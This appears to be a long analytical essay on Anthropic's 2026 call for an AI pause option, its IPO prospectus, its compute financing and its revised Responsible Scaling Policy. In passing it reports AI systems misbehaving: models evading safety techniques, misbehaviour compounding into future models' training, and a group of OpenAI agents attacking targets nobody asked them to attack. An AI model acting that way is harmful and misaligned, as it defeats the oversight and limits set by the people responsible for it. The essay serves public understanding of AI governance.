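Gizmodo's legal premise is therefore wrong. Investors who bought shares in November could not have forced Anthropic to keep training, and the founders could probably have stopped if they had wanted to. Gizmodo's conclusion may still be right for financial reasons. Anthropic needs enormous sums for compute, its staff own shares, and a company that disappoints the market will have more trouble selling shares the next time.

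Sharma imagined how that pressure would work inside a company. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team has promised customers a delivery date, and the finance chief expects a shortfall for the quarter. Sharma advised boards to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch, so that waiting does not cause a financial crisis. Anthropic's legal form allows it to accept such a loss, but the company would still need the money to cover it.

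On 2 June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. A week later, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and expected the prospectus to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, a fall of up to 2.5 points or a rise of up to 0.5.

### Which way a warning should move the price

A warning that AI may soon build its own successors is both good and bad news for investors. The technology may become valuable sooner than expected, but governments or the labs themselves may then stop Anthropic from profiting from it.

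According to a June article in the Miami Herald, most valuations of AI companies assume that capability and revenue will grow smoothly, but a loss of control would end that growth. The article included advice that investors should calculate separate valuations for a pause and for a forced stop, and pay less for companies with weaker safety controls.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two effects work against each other. Suppose Anthropic would be worth $600 billion if AI progress stayed ordinary, $1,600 billion if AI sped up its own development and the company could sell the results, and $400 billion if the speed-up led to a halt. Suppose also that, before reading the essay, investors saw a 40% chance of a speed-up and a 10% chance that a speed-up would lead to a halt. The company's expected value if there is a speed-up is then 90% of $1,600 billion plus 10% of $400 billion,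 or $1,480 billion. Its expected value overall is 60% of $600 billion plus 40% of $1,480 billion, or $952 billion.

| Investors' reaction to the essay | Chance of a speed-up | Chance of a halt if it happens | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 40% | 10% | $952 billion |
| They believe only the claims about Claude | 50% | 10% | $1,040 billion |
| They also take the pause seriously | 50% | 30% | $920 billion |

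With these numbers, the essay raises the company's value as long as investors think the chance of a halt is below about 25%. The accusation that Anthropic was talking up its shares therefore depends on investors not taking the pause very seriously. That is reasonable to expect, given how many conditions Favaro and Clark attached. By the same reasoning, the heavy hedging Gizmodo complained about would have helped the share price.

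Nobody could observe the call's effect on Anthropic's valuation, because the company had no publicly traded shares in June and the investors in the May round had already agreed on their price.

### What Anthropic told investors in October

The Miami Herald article proposed using Anthropic's prospectus as a test. If the lawyers and bankers allowed the language about slowing down into its list of risks, the article said, "the warning was real".

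Much of the alarm in the June essay reappeared in Anthropic's S-1 filing, published on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which had gone public in June, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern the company said some of its own staff held.

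One passage in the prospectus closely matches the June essay's warning about misbehaviour that compounds from one model to the next. Anthropic told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. If a model misbehaved while doing this work, it could introduce flaws into "the training of future models", Nolan reported.

Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the filing, counted nine safety risk factors, including recursive self-improvement. Six of the nine were about AI itself. Anthropic also acknowledged that models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

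The prospectus is more modest about slowing down than the June essay, which was about stopping development. Sharma reported that, in the prospectus, Anthropic said its assessments might lead it to delay a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use, which are all decisions about finished products. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that the company would let in outside evaluators whether or not its competitors did, but would slow development only if the whole industry did. That is close to the position Favaro and Clark took in June.

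The critics get more support from Mowshowitz's reading that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop" and that the company says it will lose to its competitors if it fails. Favaro and Clark had used that phrase in June for a future in which AI agents can build and train models themselves. Anthropic was thus asking the public for a way to slow that development while telling investors that its business depended on achieving it.

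Those two statements are compatible. A company can race because nobody has agreed to stop and still want an agreement to stop. But investors have now funded the race, and such an agreement would take away part of what they paid for.

Readers disagreed about how frightening the prospectus was. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called its warnings "the wildest IPO risk factors in history", while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because Mills was comparing the document with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz with what people who worry about AI believe. If Mowshowitz is right, that weakens the hype theory, because Anthropic would have had little reason to tone down the danger for investors if fear helped sell shares.

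The State of AI, a news site, argued that talk of extinction had long carried little risk for Anthropic and even helped its brand, whereas a company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. That is a good reason to take the disclosures seriously, but liability also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders who lose money can hardly complain about a risk that the prospectus described. A cynical company with competent lawyers would have included much the same warnings, so the Miami Herald's test of sincerity was too easy to pass.

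### The price range and the first day of trading

According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, SEC procedure required Anthropic to wait at least 15 days after its public filing before starting its road show, so the road show could begin no earlier than 10 November. Fortune reported that day that the company had set a price range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion, during a sell-off in AI stocks. Another Fortune headline that day called the valuation "lower-than-expected".

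Amodei's pitch to investors was mostly hopeful. He said in the road show video that "we can create an age of miracles" if Anthropic did its work right, but added that it had to manage the risks carefully while running a viable business. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quoted the video and gave the planned range as $70 to $78 a share.

The final price of $83 valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That was about 55% more than its valuation in May. The company raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described as a record, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion.

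Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50. The price fell to about $97 within half an hour and ended the day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The closing price was 17% above the $83 IPO price, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, noted that US share indexes had reached seven-month lows.

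Investors did not shun Anthropic, although it had told them its product might endanger humanity and Amodei had spent part of the autumn urging the industry to slow down. But the success of the IPO is poor evidence that these warnings raised the price, because Anthropic's financial results are a simpler explanation. Huxiu reported second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, nearly 15 times as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic's first quarterly operating profit. Growth then slowed, but third-quarter revenue still rose 45% from the second quarter, to $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz.

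### The shares on 30 November

Investors could react to an actual delay eleven days after the debut, when Amodei announced before the market opened on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares opened roughly 7% higher.

At face value, the rise counts against Gizmodo's theory and supports the critics who think caution is profitable, because shareholders who wanted Anthropic to move as fast as possible should have sold. But Amodei's post contained a lot of other news. He said Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders, from building models to work such as alignment and security, and had made its models harder to steal.

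Amodei also asked lawmakers for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and a limit on recursive self-improvement. He suggested that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. An investor might have bought shares because these rules looked likely to favour Anthropic, or because a 14-day wait looked mild.

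Rumours over the weekend make the rise even harder to interpret. According to Nolan, industry insiders said Anthropic had used AI to find a way of defeating encryption, which protects most private traffic on the internet. The company had not confirmed this, and some experts thought the claims were overblown. The story could have attracted buyers by making Claude seem more powerful. It could also have made them fear an accident, in which case Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident had caused the delay would have reassured them.

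A 7% rise was also not large for this stock, which had lost about 13% in its first half hour of trading. To isolate the effect of the delay, an analyst would have to subtract the movement of the market and of other AI shares that morning, then compare the remainder with the stock's usual swings. Anthropic had been public for less than two weeks, so there was little trading history for that comparison. An opening price can also reverse within minutes, as it did on 19 November.

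Even if the delay pleased investors, Anthropic had already sold its shares at $83, so the rise in price added nothing to the $81.3 billion from the IPO. It did make the founders and employees richer, and it could help the company raise money later. The rise is also weak evidence of how investors would respond to the kind of pause discussed in June, which could last much longer than six weeks and would have no fixed end.

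## The $35 billion compute financing announced on 9 June 2026

Anthropic's purchases are better evidence of what it expected than its share price is, because a company has to order chips and data centres long before it can use them. Days after the June essay, lenders announced about $35 billion of financing for chips that Anthropic would rent for five years.

Broadcom (2026), which designs and supplies chips, announced the deal jointly with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Their press release is dated 9 June, but Tech Times dated the announcement 10 June. The three companies set up a platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for leading AI labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, through 2028. The first $35 billion would finance more than one gigawatt for Anthropic.

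A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor or the average consumption of 800,000 American homes. AI companies measure data centres in gigawatts because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run.

### Who borrows, who owns the chips and who pays

Anthropic did not borrow the money. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the borrower is a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal. It buys racks of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and repays the debt, which Epoch AI put at $34.5 billion in three parts:

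| Part of the debt | Interest rate | Protection for lenders |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Broadcom's guarantee |
| $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom's guarantee |
| $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No guarantee, and repaid last |

If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the racks sold, and would then pay the protected lenders whatever they were still owed. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, found in Broadcom's accounts that Broadcom had capped this guarantee at $29 billion.

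The companies did not announce the rent, but the debt allows a rough estimate. Repaying $34.5 billion in equal instalments over five years, at an average interest rate of about 6%, takes roughly $8.2 billion a year. The actual rent could be lower if the lenders expect to recover some of their money by selling used chips. It could also be higher, because the vehicle also used some equity, as Quartz (2026) reported, and its owners will want a return. Electricity and the buildings cost extra.

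Apollo (2026) called the deal "the largest private financing ever executed" and said the capacity would start to arrive in mid-2026. The lenders pay out in about 16 stages as the racks are installed, and Epoch AI expected them to have paid about $24 billion by the summer of 2027. The racks go into five data centres that Anthropic rents through a company called Fluidstack. Separate loans of about $15.2 billion pay for those buildings, which can supply 1.43 gigawatts to computing equipment.

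Anthropic also has a contract worth about $35 billion with Lambda, a cloud company, but the matching figures are a coincidence. Under that contract, which became public on 31 August, Lambda sells Anthropic a cloud service. The June deal finances chips that Anthropic leases.

### The contrast with the call for a pause

Tech Times contrasted the June deal with Amodei's argument, made the same week, that governments should be able to block dangerous models. It wrote that the contrast was "not simply a story about corporate hypocrisy", because a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind without stopping anyone else. It found Anthropic's position coherent but considered it a weakness that every lab can say the same. It also argued that each new data centre and chip order makes it harder for the labs to slow down together.

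A harsher critic could argue that Anthropic neither expected nor wanted a pause, because a company that did either would not have signed up for years of computing capacity.

The financing was under way before Anthropic called for a pause option in June 2026, so the dates don't support the simplest version of the accusation, in which Anthropic made that call and then sought more compute. The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) reported that the two firms were already offering the debt to other investors in late May. Both press releases describe the capacity as previously announced, and TradeInformer's *Apollo leads $35 billion Broadcom AI financing tied to Anthropic expansion* traced it to plans that Anthropic outlined in October 2025. Still, Anthropic knew about the deal when it published the essay.

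The argument also equates wanting a pause with expecting one. A company can support a pause and still buy compute in case it doesn't happen. The June essay said that verification regimes had taken decades to build, which gave little reason to expect a pause soon, and the purchase is consistent with that.

Even a company that thought a pause was fairly likely might buy the capacity. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has described planning for a wide range of possible demand because compute takes so long to arrive, according to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Anthropic would waste money if it ordered too much and a pause came, but it could fall behind for years if it ordered too little and there was no pause.

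The purchase is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic thought an early pause unlikely, and poor evidence about whether it would have welcomed one.

### Training models and serving customers

The critic also assumes that the chips would be useless during a pause. But Apollo said Anthropic's new capacity was for serving customers as well as training, and Anthropic could keep serving customers if only training stopped.

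Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which is 27% of Downing's total. Kahn's $9.7 billion figure for research is larger than Downing's total, so it must include other costs or be a mistake.

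If Anthropic had stopped all research and development at that point, customers would have had to use nearly four times as much compute to keep its machines busy. Revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. If customer use grew at that rate, it would quadruple in under a year, but more capacity would arrive in that time.

Demand might also grow more slowly without new models. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with Rao, reports him saying that even consumers switch immediately when a new version of Claude Opus comes out. In a joint pause, neither Anthropic nor its competitors would have a newer model to offer, so Anthropic would probably keep most of its customers but might struggle to sell them much more.

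Rao also said that Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even when this makes it harder to serve customers. This shows that Anthropic bought the capacity largely to build better models, so a defender can't describe the June deal as a purchase for customers alone. But Rao was describing priorities in a race, and we can't infer from this what the company would do in a joint pause.

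A pause would not have to stop all research either. The pause discussed in the June essay was meant to give alignment research time to catch up, and that work needs chips too. It had plenty of room to grow, since Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

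The division between research and customers could even be the thing that labs agree to limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, discusses an estimate by METR that AI itself caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below half, because Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute, and concludes that rules limiting research compute look more attractive. The post uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

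(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In this model, if labour stays the same, halving research compute slows progress by about 27% and cutting it by 90% slows progress by about 65%. Data centres could keep serving customers under a limit on research compute, so a company could own many chips and still comply. But if Tadepalli is right, a company that adds research compute also speeds up the process the June essay warned about.

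### Commitments of $895 billion

The June deal is a small part of what Anthropic has promised to spend. The published totals rose through the autumn, partly because they counted different things. In September, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) put the total at $518 billion. When the prospectus became public on 26 October, Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the prospectus a week later, giving a total of about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The payments are spread over about two decades.

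Anthropic can't easily get out of most of these commitments. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that about $213.8 billion of the total depended on conditions that had not yet been met or came with a right to terminate. The remaining $682 billion or so, 76% of the total, had neither. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

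Fixed costs make a pause more expensive. A lab that rents chips by the day can stop training and save the rent, which offsets some of the business it loses, but a lab that has committed to pay for years still owes the rent, though it may find another use for the chips. This weakens 锦缎's theory that a slowdown would let the labs spend less on their arms race, because Anthropic would save little on the orders it has already placed.

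Anthropic could probably afford a short pause. Cape Fear Advisors reported that $69.8 billion of its compute commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, so if sales stopped growing it would take in about $68 billion over a year. That would nearly cover the compute but leave nothing for salaries and other costs. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and the IPO later added to this.

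A long pause would be much harder to pay for, because about $826 billion falls due after September 2027. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, judged that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for it to recoup its compute spending. If a pause kept revenue near its present level for several years, Anthropic would have to renegotiate its contracts or find someone else to use the chips.

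A pause would also hurt other companies. Tech Times noted that a slowdown could upset lenders' assumptions about repayment and suppliers' chip orders. Broadcom has guaranteed most of the June debt, so it would have a direct financial reason to oppose any pause that threatened Anthropic's rent payments.

Anthropic kept adding to its compute commitments after Amodei called for a slowdown in September. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported another large chip financing in early November. Compute took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. The spending had been growing about fourfold a year since 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You), so the expansion began before the pause call and did not visibly slow after it.

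### Two labs deciding whether to stop

Tech Times called the race a collective-action problem, in which each lab does what makes sense for itself and all of them end up worse off. A small table with invented numbers shows how that can happen. In it, two labs each decide whether to stop or continue, and each scores the outcome from 0 to 4, counting both its profits and its safety.

| | Lab B stops | Lab B continues |
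|---|---|---|
| **Lab A stops** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **Lab A continues** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both labs like a joint stop best. Lab A prefers to stop if it knows Lab B will stop too, because 4 is better than 3. If it knows Lab B will continue, it prefers to continue, because 2 is better than 0. If the labs can't check on each other, both may continue even though neither wants to.

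Stopping is better for Lab A only if it thinks the probability *p* that Lab B will stop is above two thirds. Stopping gives Lab A 4*p* on average, while continuing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The June essay's emphasis on verification therefore makes sense for a lab with these preferences, because seeing that Lab B has stopped would be enough to persuade Lab A to stop too.

If each lab also has long contracts for chips it would not need during a pause, and the wasted rent lowers its payoff by half a point whenever it pauses, Lab A would have to be more than 83% sure that Lab B would pause too. If the loss were a full point, no amount of confidence would be enough. Compute contracts can therefore undermine a pause that both labs originally wanted, which is the best reason to worry about Anthropic's spending even if its call for a pause option is sincere.

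Changing one payoff is enough to make Lab A insincere. If it scored 5, rather than 3, by continuing after Lab B had stopped, it would continue whatever Lab B did and would break any agreement it could break unnoticed. It would still prefer a joint stop to a race, 4 to 2, so it could publicly call for a joint stop just as the sincere lab does. As long as Lab B continues, the sincere and insincere versions of Lab A both keep building.

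A more cynical lab might dislike even a joint stop and call for one only because it was sure nobody would agree. Anthropic's expansion can't show which kind of lab it is, since any of these labs would have kept buying chips while its competitors did.

### Contracts that leave room for a pause

A lab that hoped for a pause would behave differently from one that never meant to stop if stopping became possible, and some of the difference could show earlier. The first lab would try to make a pause less expensive, for example by negotiating the right to delay deliveries or suspend rent if its main competitors verifiably stopped. The second would have no reason to pay for that right.

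One of Anthropic's contracts came close to this in May. SpaceX, which trains the Grok models and also rents out computing capacity, disclosed in a filing that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either side could leave with 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). By October the deal was larger and less flexible. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put it at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, with no notice possible before January 2027.

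Being able to exit the SpaceX agreements is still valuable to Anthropic. Short-term compute cost it $5 billion in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill, and Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up the SpaceX capacity first. If Anthropic gave notice as early as the contracts allow, it could be out of both agreements by the end of May 2027.

However, nothing suggests that Anthropic negotiated the exit with a pause in mind. SpaceX has the same right, and may want the chips back for its own models. Anthropic told investors that it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. That is sensible for a growing business, but it would commit the company to contracts it can't leave. The conditions on the $213.8 billion wouldn't make a pause much easier either, because the examples Anthropic gave concern whether suppliers can secure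 financing, buildings and regulatory approval.

Anthropic keeps some flexibility in the data centres where it leases its own chips, because it secures the buildings early and commits to the chips only once its needs are "more certain". A lab could use the same arrangement to prepare for a pause, although Anthropic presents it as a way to manage demand.

A clause giving Anthropic the right to suspend rent during a joint pause need not be ruinously expensive. In the June deal, lenders without Broadcom's guarantee charged 2.75 percentage points more than lenders on the $24 billion part that Broadcom guaranteed. If a pause clause had raised the interest on that $24 billion by as much, it would have cost about $660 million a year, or about 1% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. This is only a rough guide, because lenders might charge more for a risk they had never priced, or refuse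 it altogether. But a company that could show it had asked for such a clause would have good evidence of its intentions.

Giving up the chips would show less restraint than it appears to, because others could use them. If Anthropic stopped paying under the June deal, Broadcom could have the racks sold or find another user for them, quite possibly a competing AI lab. SpaceX could train Grok on any capacity that Anthropic returned to it. A joint pause would have to cover both who gives up the chips and what the next user does with them.

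Outsiders could also watch how Anthropic uses the compute it has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives estimates of how the company divides its compute, which it expects would shift if labs coordinated on pacing. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. One week of self-reported figures proves little. Regular figures checked by outsiders would be harder to fake and could help expose a lab that secretly kept training during a pause.

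The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is the closest thing so far to a real test of whether Anthropic can pause despite its compute spending. Anthropic went ahead with it even though it had earlier dropped a promise to stop alone and still had compute bills to pay. The delay costs far less than the kind of pause the essay discussed, but it shows that heavy spending on chips did not prevent Anthropic from holding back a training run.

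## The charge that the call committed Anthropic to nothing

Many critics objected to Anthropic asking for a pause, but others wanted a pause and complained that the company hadn't asked for one. They feared that people would mistake a carefully hedged essay for progress.

### Critics who wanted a pause

The group ControlAI campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI more competent than people at everything. Five days after the June essay, it published *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, telling supporters not to take "deliberately vague statements as wins".

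ControlAI argued that Anthropic and OpenAI use the same method of acknowledging a wide range of risks and benefits while committing to nothing specific. Worried employees and politicians can then hear concern, it argued, while investors and technology enthusiasts hear that development will continue. ControlAI cited a CNN interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Clark whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause. Clark began by saying that the company had built powerful technology and "We're going to keep building it". The group also recalled that two years earlier Amodei had called a pause the "most extreme" version of an "extreme position".

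ControlAI was right about the text, and Anthropic's own spokesperson told Business Insider much the same thing. ControlAI's claim that the vagueness was meant to deceive has weaker support. Its clearest examples of a company changing its message are about OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress for regulation in 2023, but by 2025 the company was warning that regulation would make America lose its edge over China. ControlAI extended the pattern to Anthropic partly because Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. It also left out the rest of Clark's answer on CNN, where he talked about taking the industry's foot off the gas pedal.

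Part of this dispute is about how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects AI to go well if developers take precautions would want the option to pause but would not want to use it yet. ControlAI believes that superintelligence threatens human extinction and that no company or government could control it, so an option to pause without an actual pause looks like an evasion to the group.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University who writes about algorithms and society, also doubted Anthropic, although he saw little reason to worry about AI improving itself. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," he told Scientific American, and he said Amodei's blog posts suggested that Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead". Giansiracusa thought there was no chance of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk publicly agreed to one three months later, although his agreement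 alone does not amount to a slowdown. The magazine asked Anthropic how a brake on AI development would work, and the company did not reply.

### The promise Anthropic dropped in February

Just over three months before the June essay, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to stop on its own if its safeguards fell behind. That gave critics a better reason for distrust than the essay's wording did.

The promise dated from September 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on the safeguards needed before it builds or releases stronger models. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation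 GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

The promise was looser than it sounded. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed stricter safeguards that the company could not provide immediately, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were ready. It could therefore avoid a full stop if temporary measures worked well enough. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the February change, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

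Some readers doubted Anthropic's earlier promise to pause. Anthropic had written that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work lagged. One reader quoted this line in a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, and thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause until its safety measures were good enough.

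Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

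In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not say that the risk was low, but these results did not show that it was high either. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act, at a time when politicians cared more about competitiveness. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

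Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a blunter explanation that an executive gave to TIME. The executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument about impossible safeguards is the most awkward for Anthropic. Under the old wording, a safeguard that nobody could build was a reason not to train the model that needed it, but in February Anthropic treated it as a reason to change the wording. Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. Admitting the problem was more honest, but the change still removed the requirement before it could force the company to stop.

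Anthropic also gave evidence that the old policy had worked. It said that having to comply had pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put the stricter safeguards into use in May 2025. If such a requirement made Anthropic work faster on safety, losing one for more dangerous models matters more than it otherwise would.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

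The February change and the June essay look inconsistent to a critic. Anthropic gave up a promise it could have kept by itself, then said it expected to pause under conditions that only its competitors could satisfy.

Anthropic's defenders reply that both positions follow from one view of competition, in which a lab loses influence if it stops alone but gains time if other labs stop too. Roger Dearnaley made this case in a comment on StanislavKrym's post about the November delay. He supposed that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. On those odds, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely, but Anthropic could still sincerely ask everyone to slow down.

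The argument leaves out Anthropic's effect on the race. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of winning. On Dearnaley's figures, the chance of a good outcome is about 67% if Anthropic stays in and 60% if it leaves. But if competing with Anthropic makes every lab hastier, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points whichever lab wins, the 67% falls to about 57% and leaving is better. The break-even point is a loss of about 7 points.

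Amodei acknowledged in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he thought Anthropic's influence on other companies' safety practices made up for it. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to settle this, so Anthropic's position is coherent but not clearly right.

The February policy also contains some firmer promises than the June essay, in which Favaro and Clark wrote only that they "expect" Anthropic would pause. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that Anthropic had committed itself to nothing. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines, for now, as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make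 a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and Anthropic has not.

These promises leave a large gap, because neither applies when competitors are close behind and their safeguards are weak, which is roughly how Anthropic has described the race. Anthropic also warned that in many cases it would lack the information to know whether a promise applied and would have to use its judgement. The company can also keep revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, dated 8 July, was the fourth revision since February, though it still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

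The question became practical in the autumn. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had recently said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. But if the leading American companies are as close together as Amodei believes, Anthropic probably lacked the secure lead that would have obliged it to wait.

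### What became of the June promises

A company that sincerely wants a joint pause can be expected to help create the conditions for one. Favaro and Clark promised conversations, a published account of them and work on verification. They set no dates beyond "the coming months" and did not say what a finished result would look like, so almost any meeting followed by almost any paper could count as keeping the first two promises.

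It is still unclear whether Anthropic kept these promises. Neither Nolan nor the Associated Press mentioned the conversations in their reports on the November delay, but those reports were about a training run, so the omission is not evidence that Anthropic broke its promises.

Anthropic has done more on verification. In September it committed to give outside evaluators employee-like access, whether or not competitors did the same. Amodei called this access the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable, since evaluators could examine the training process as well as finished models. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators.

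Anthropic has already invited an outside reviewer, METR, to examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The estimate provides a baseline for checking whether Anthropic has slowed down. It also shows critics that Anthropic's progress was accelerating while the company discussed a slowdown.

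Having evaluators at one company still falls far short of the worldwide checks the June essay called for. An evaluator inside Anthropic cannot see a secret training run in another country, or even at an American competitor that has refused access.

Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, who has written for years about technology executives' manifestos, replied in a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by Anthropic can expose bad practice but has no comparable power to stop it. Amodei did ask governments to require the same access at other frontier companies, and a legal requirement could carry penalties.

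### From pausing to "pacing"

Amodei made the commitment on evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay which Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) dates to 12 September. He went beyond the June call for a pause option and wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

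His plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination because of legal obstacles. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

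Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". By his definition, a lab that keeps training but takes longer over safety checks is pacing itself. The essay was more urgent than the one in June but asked for something milder than a pause.

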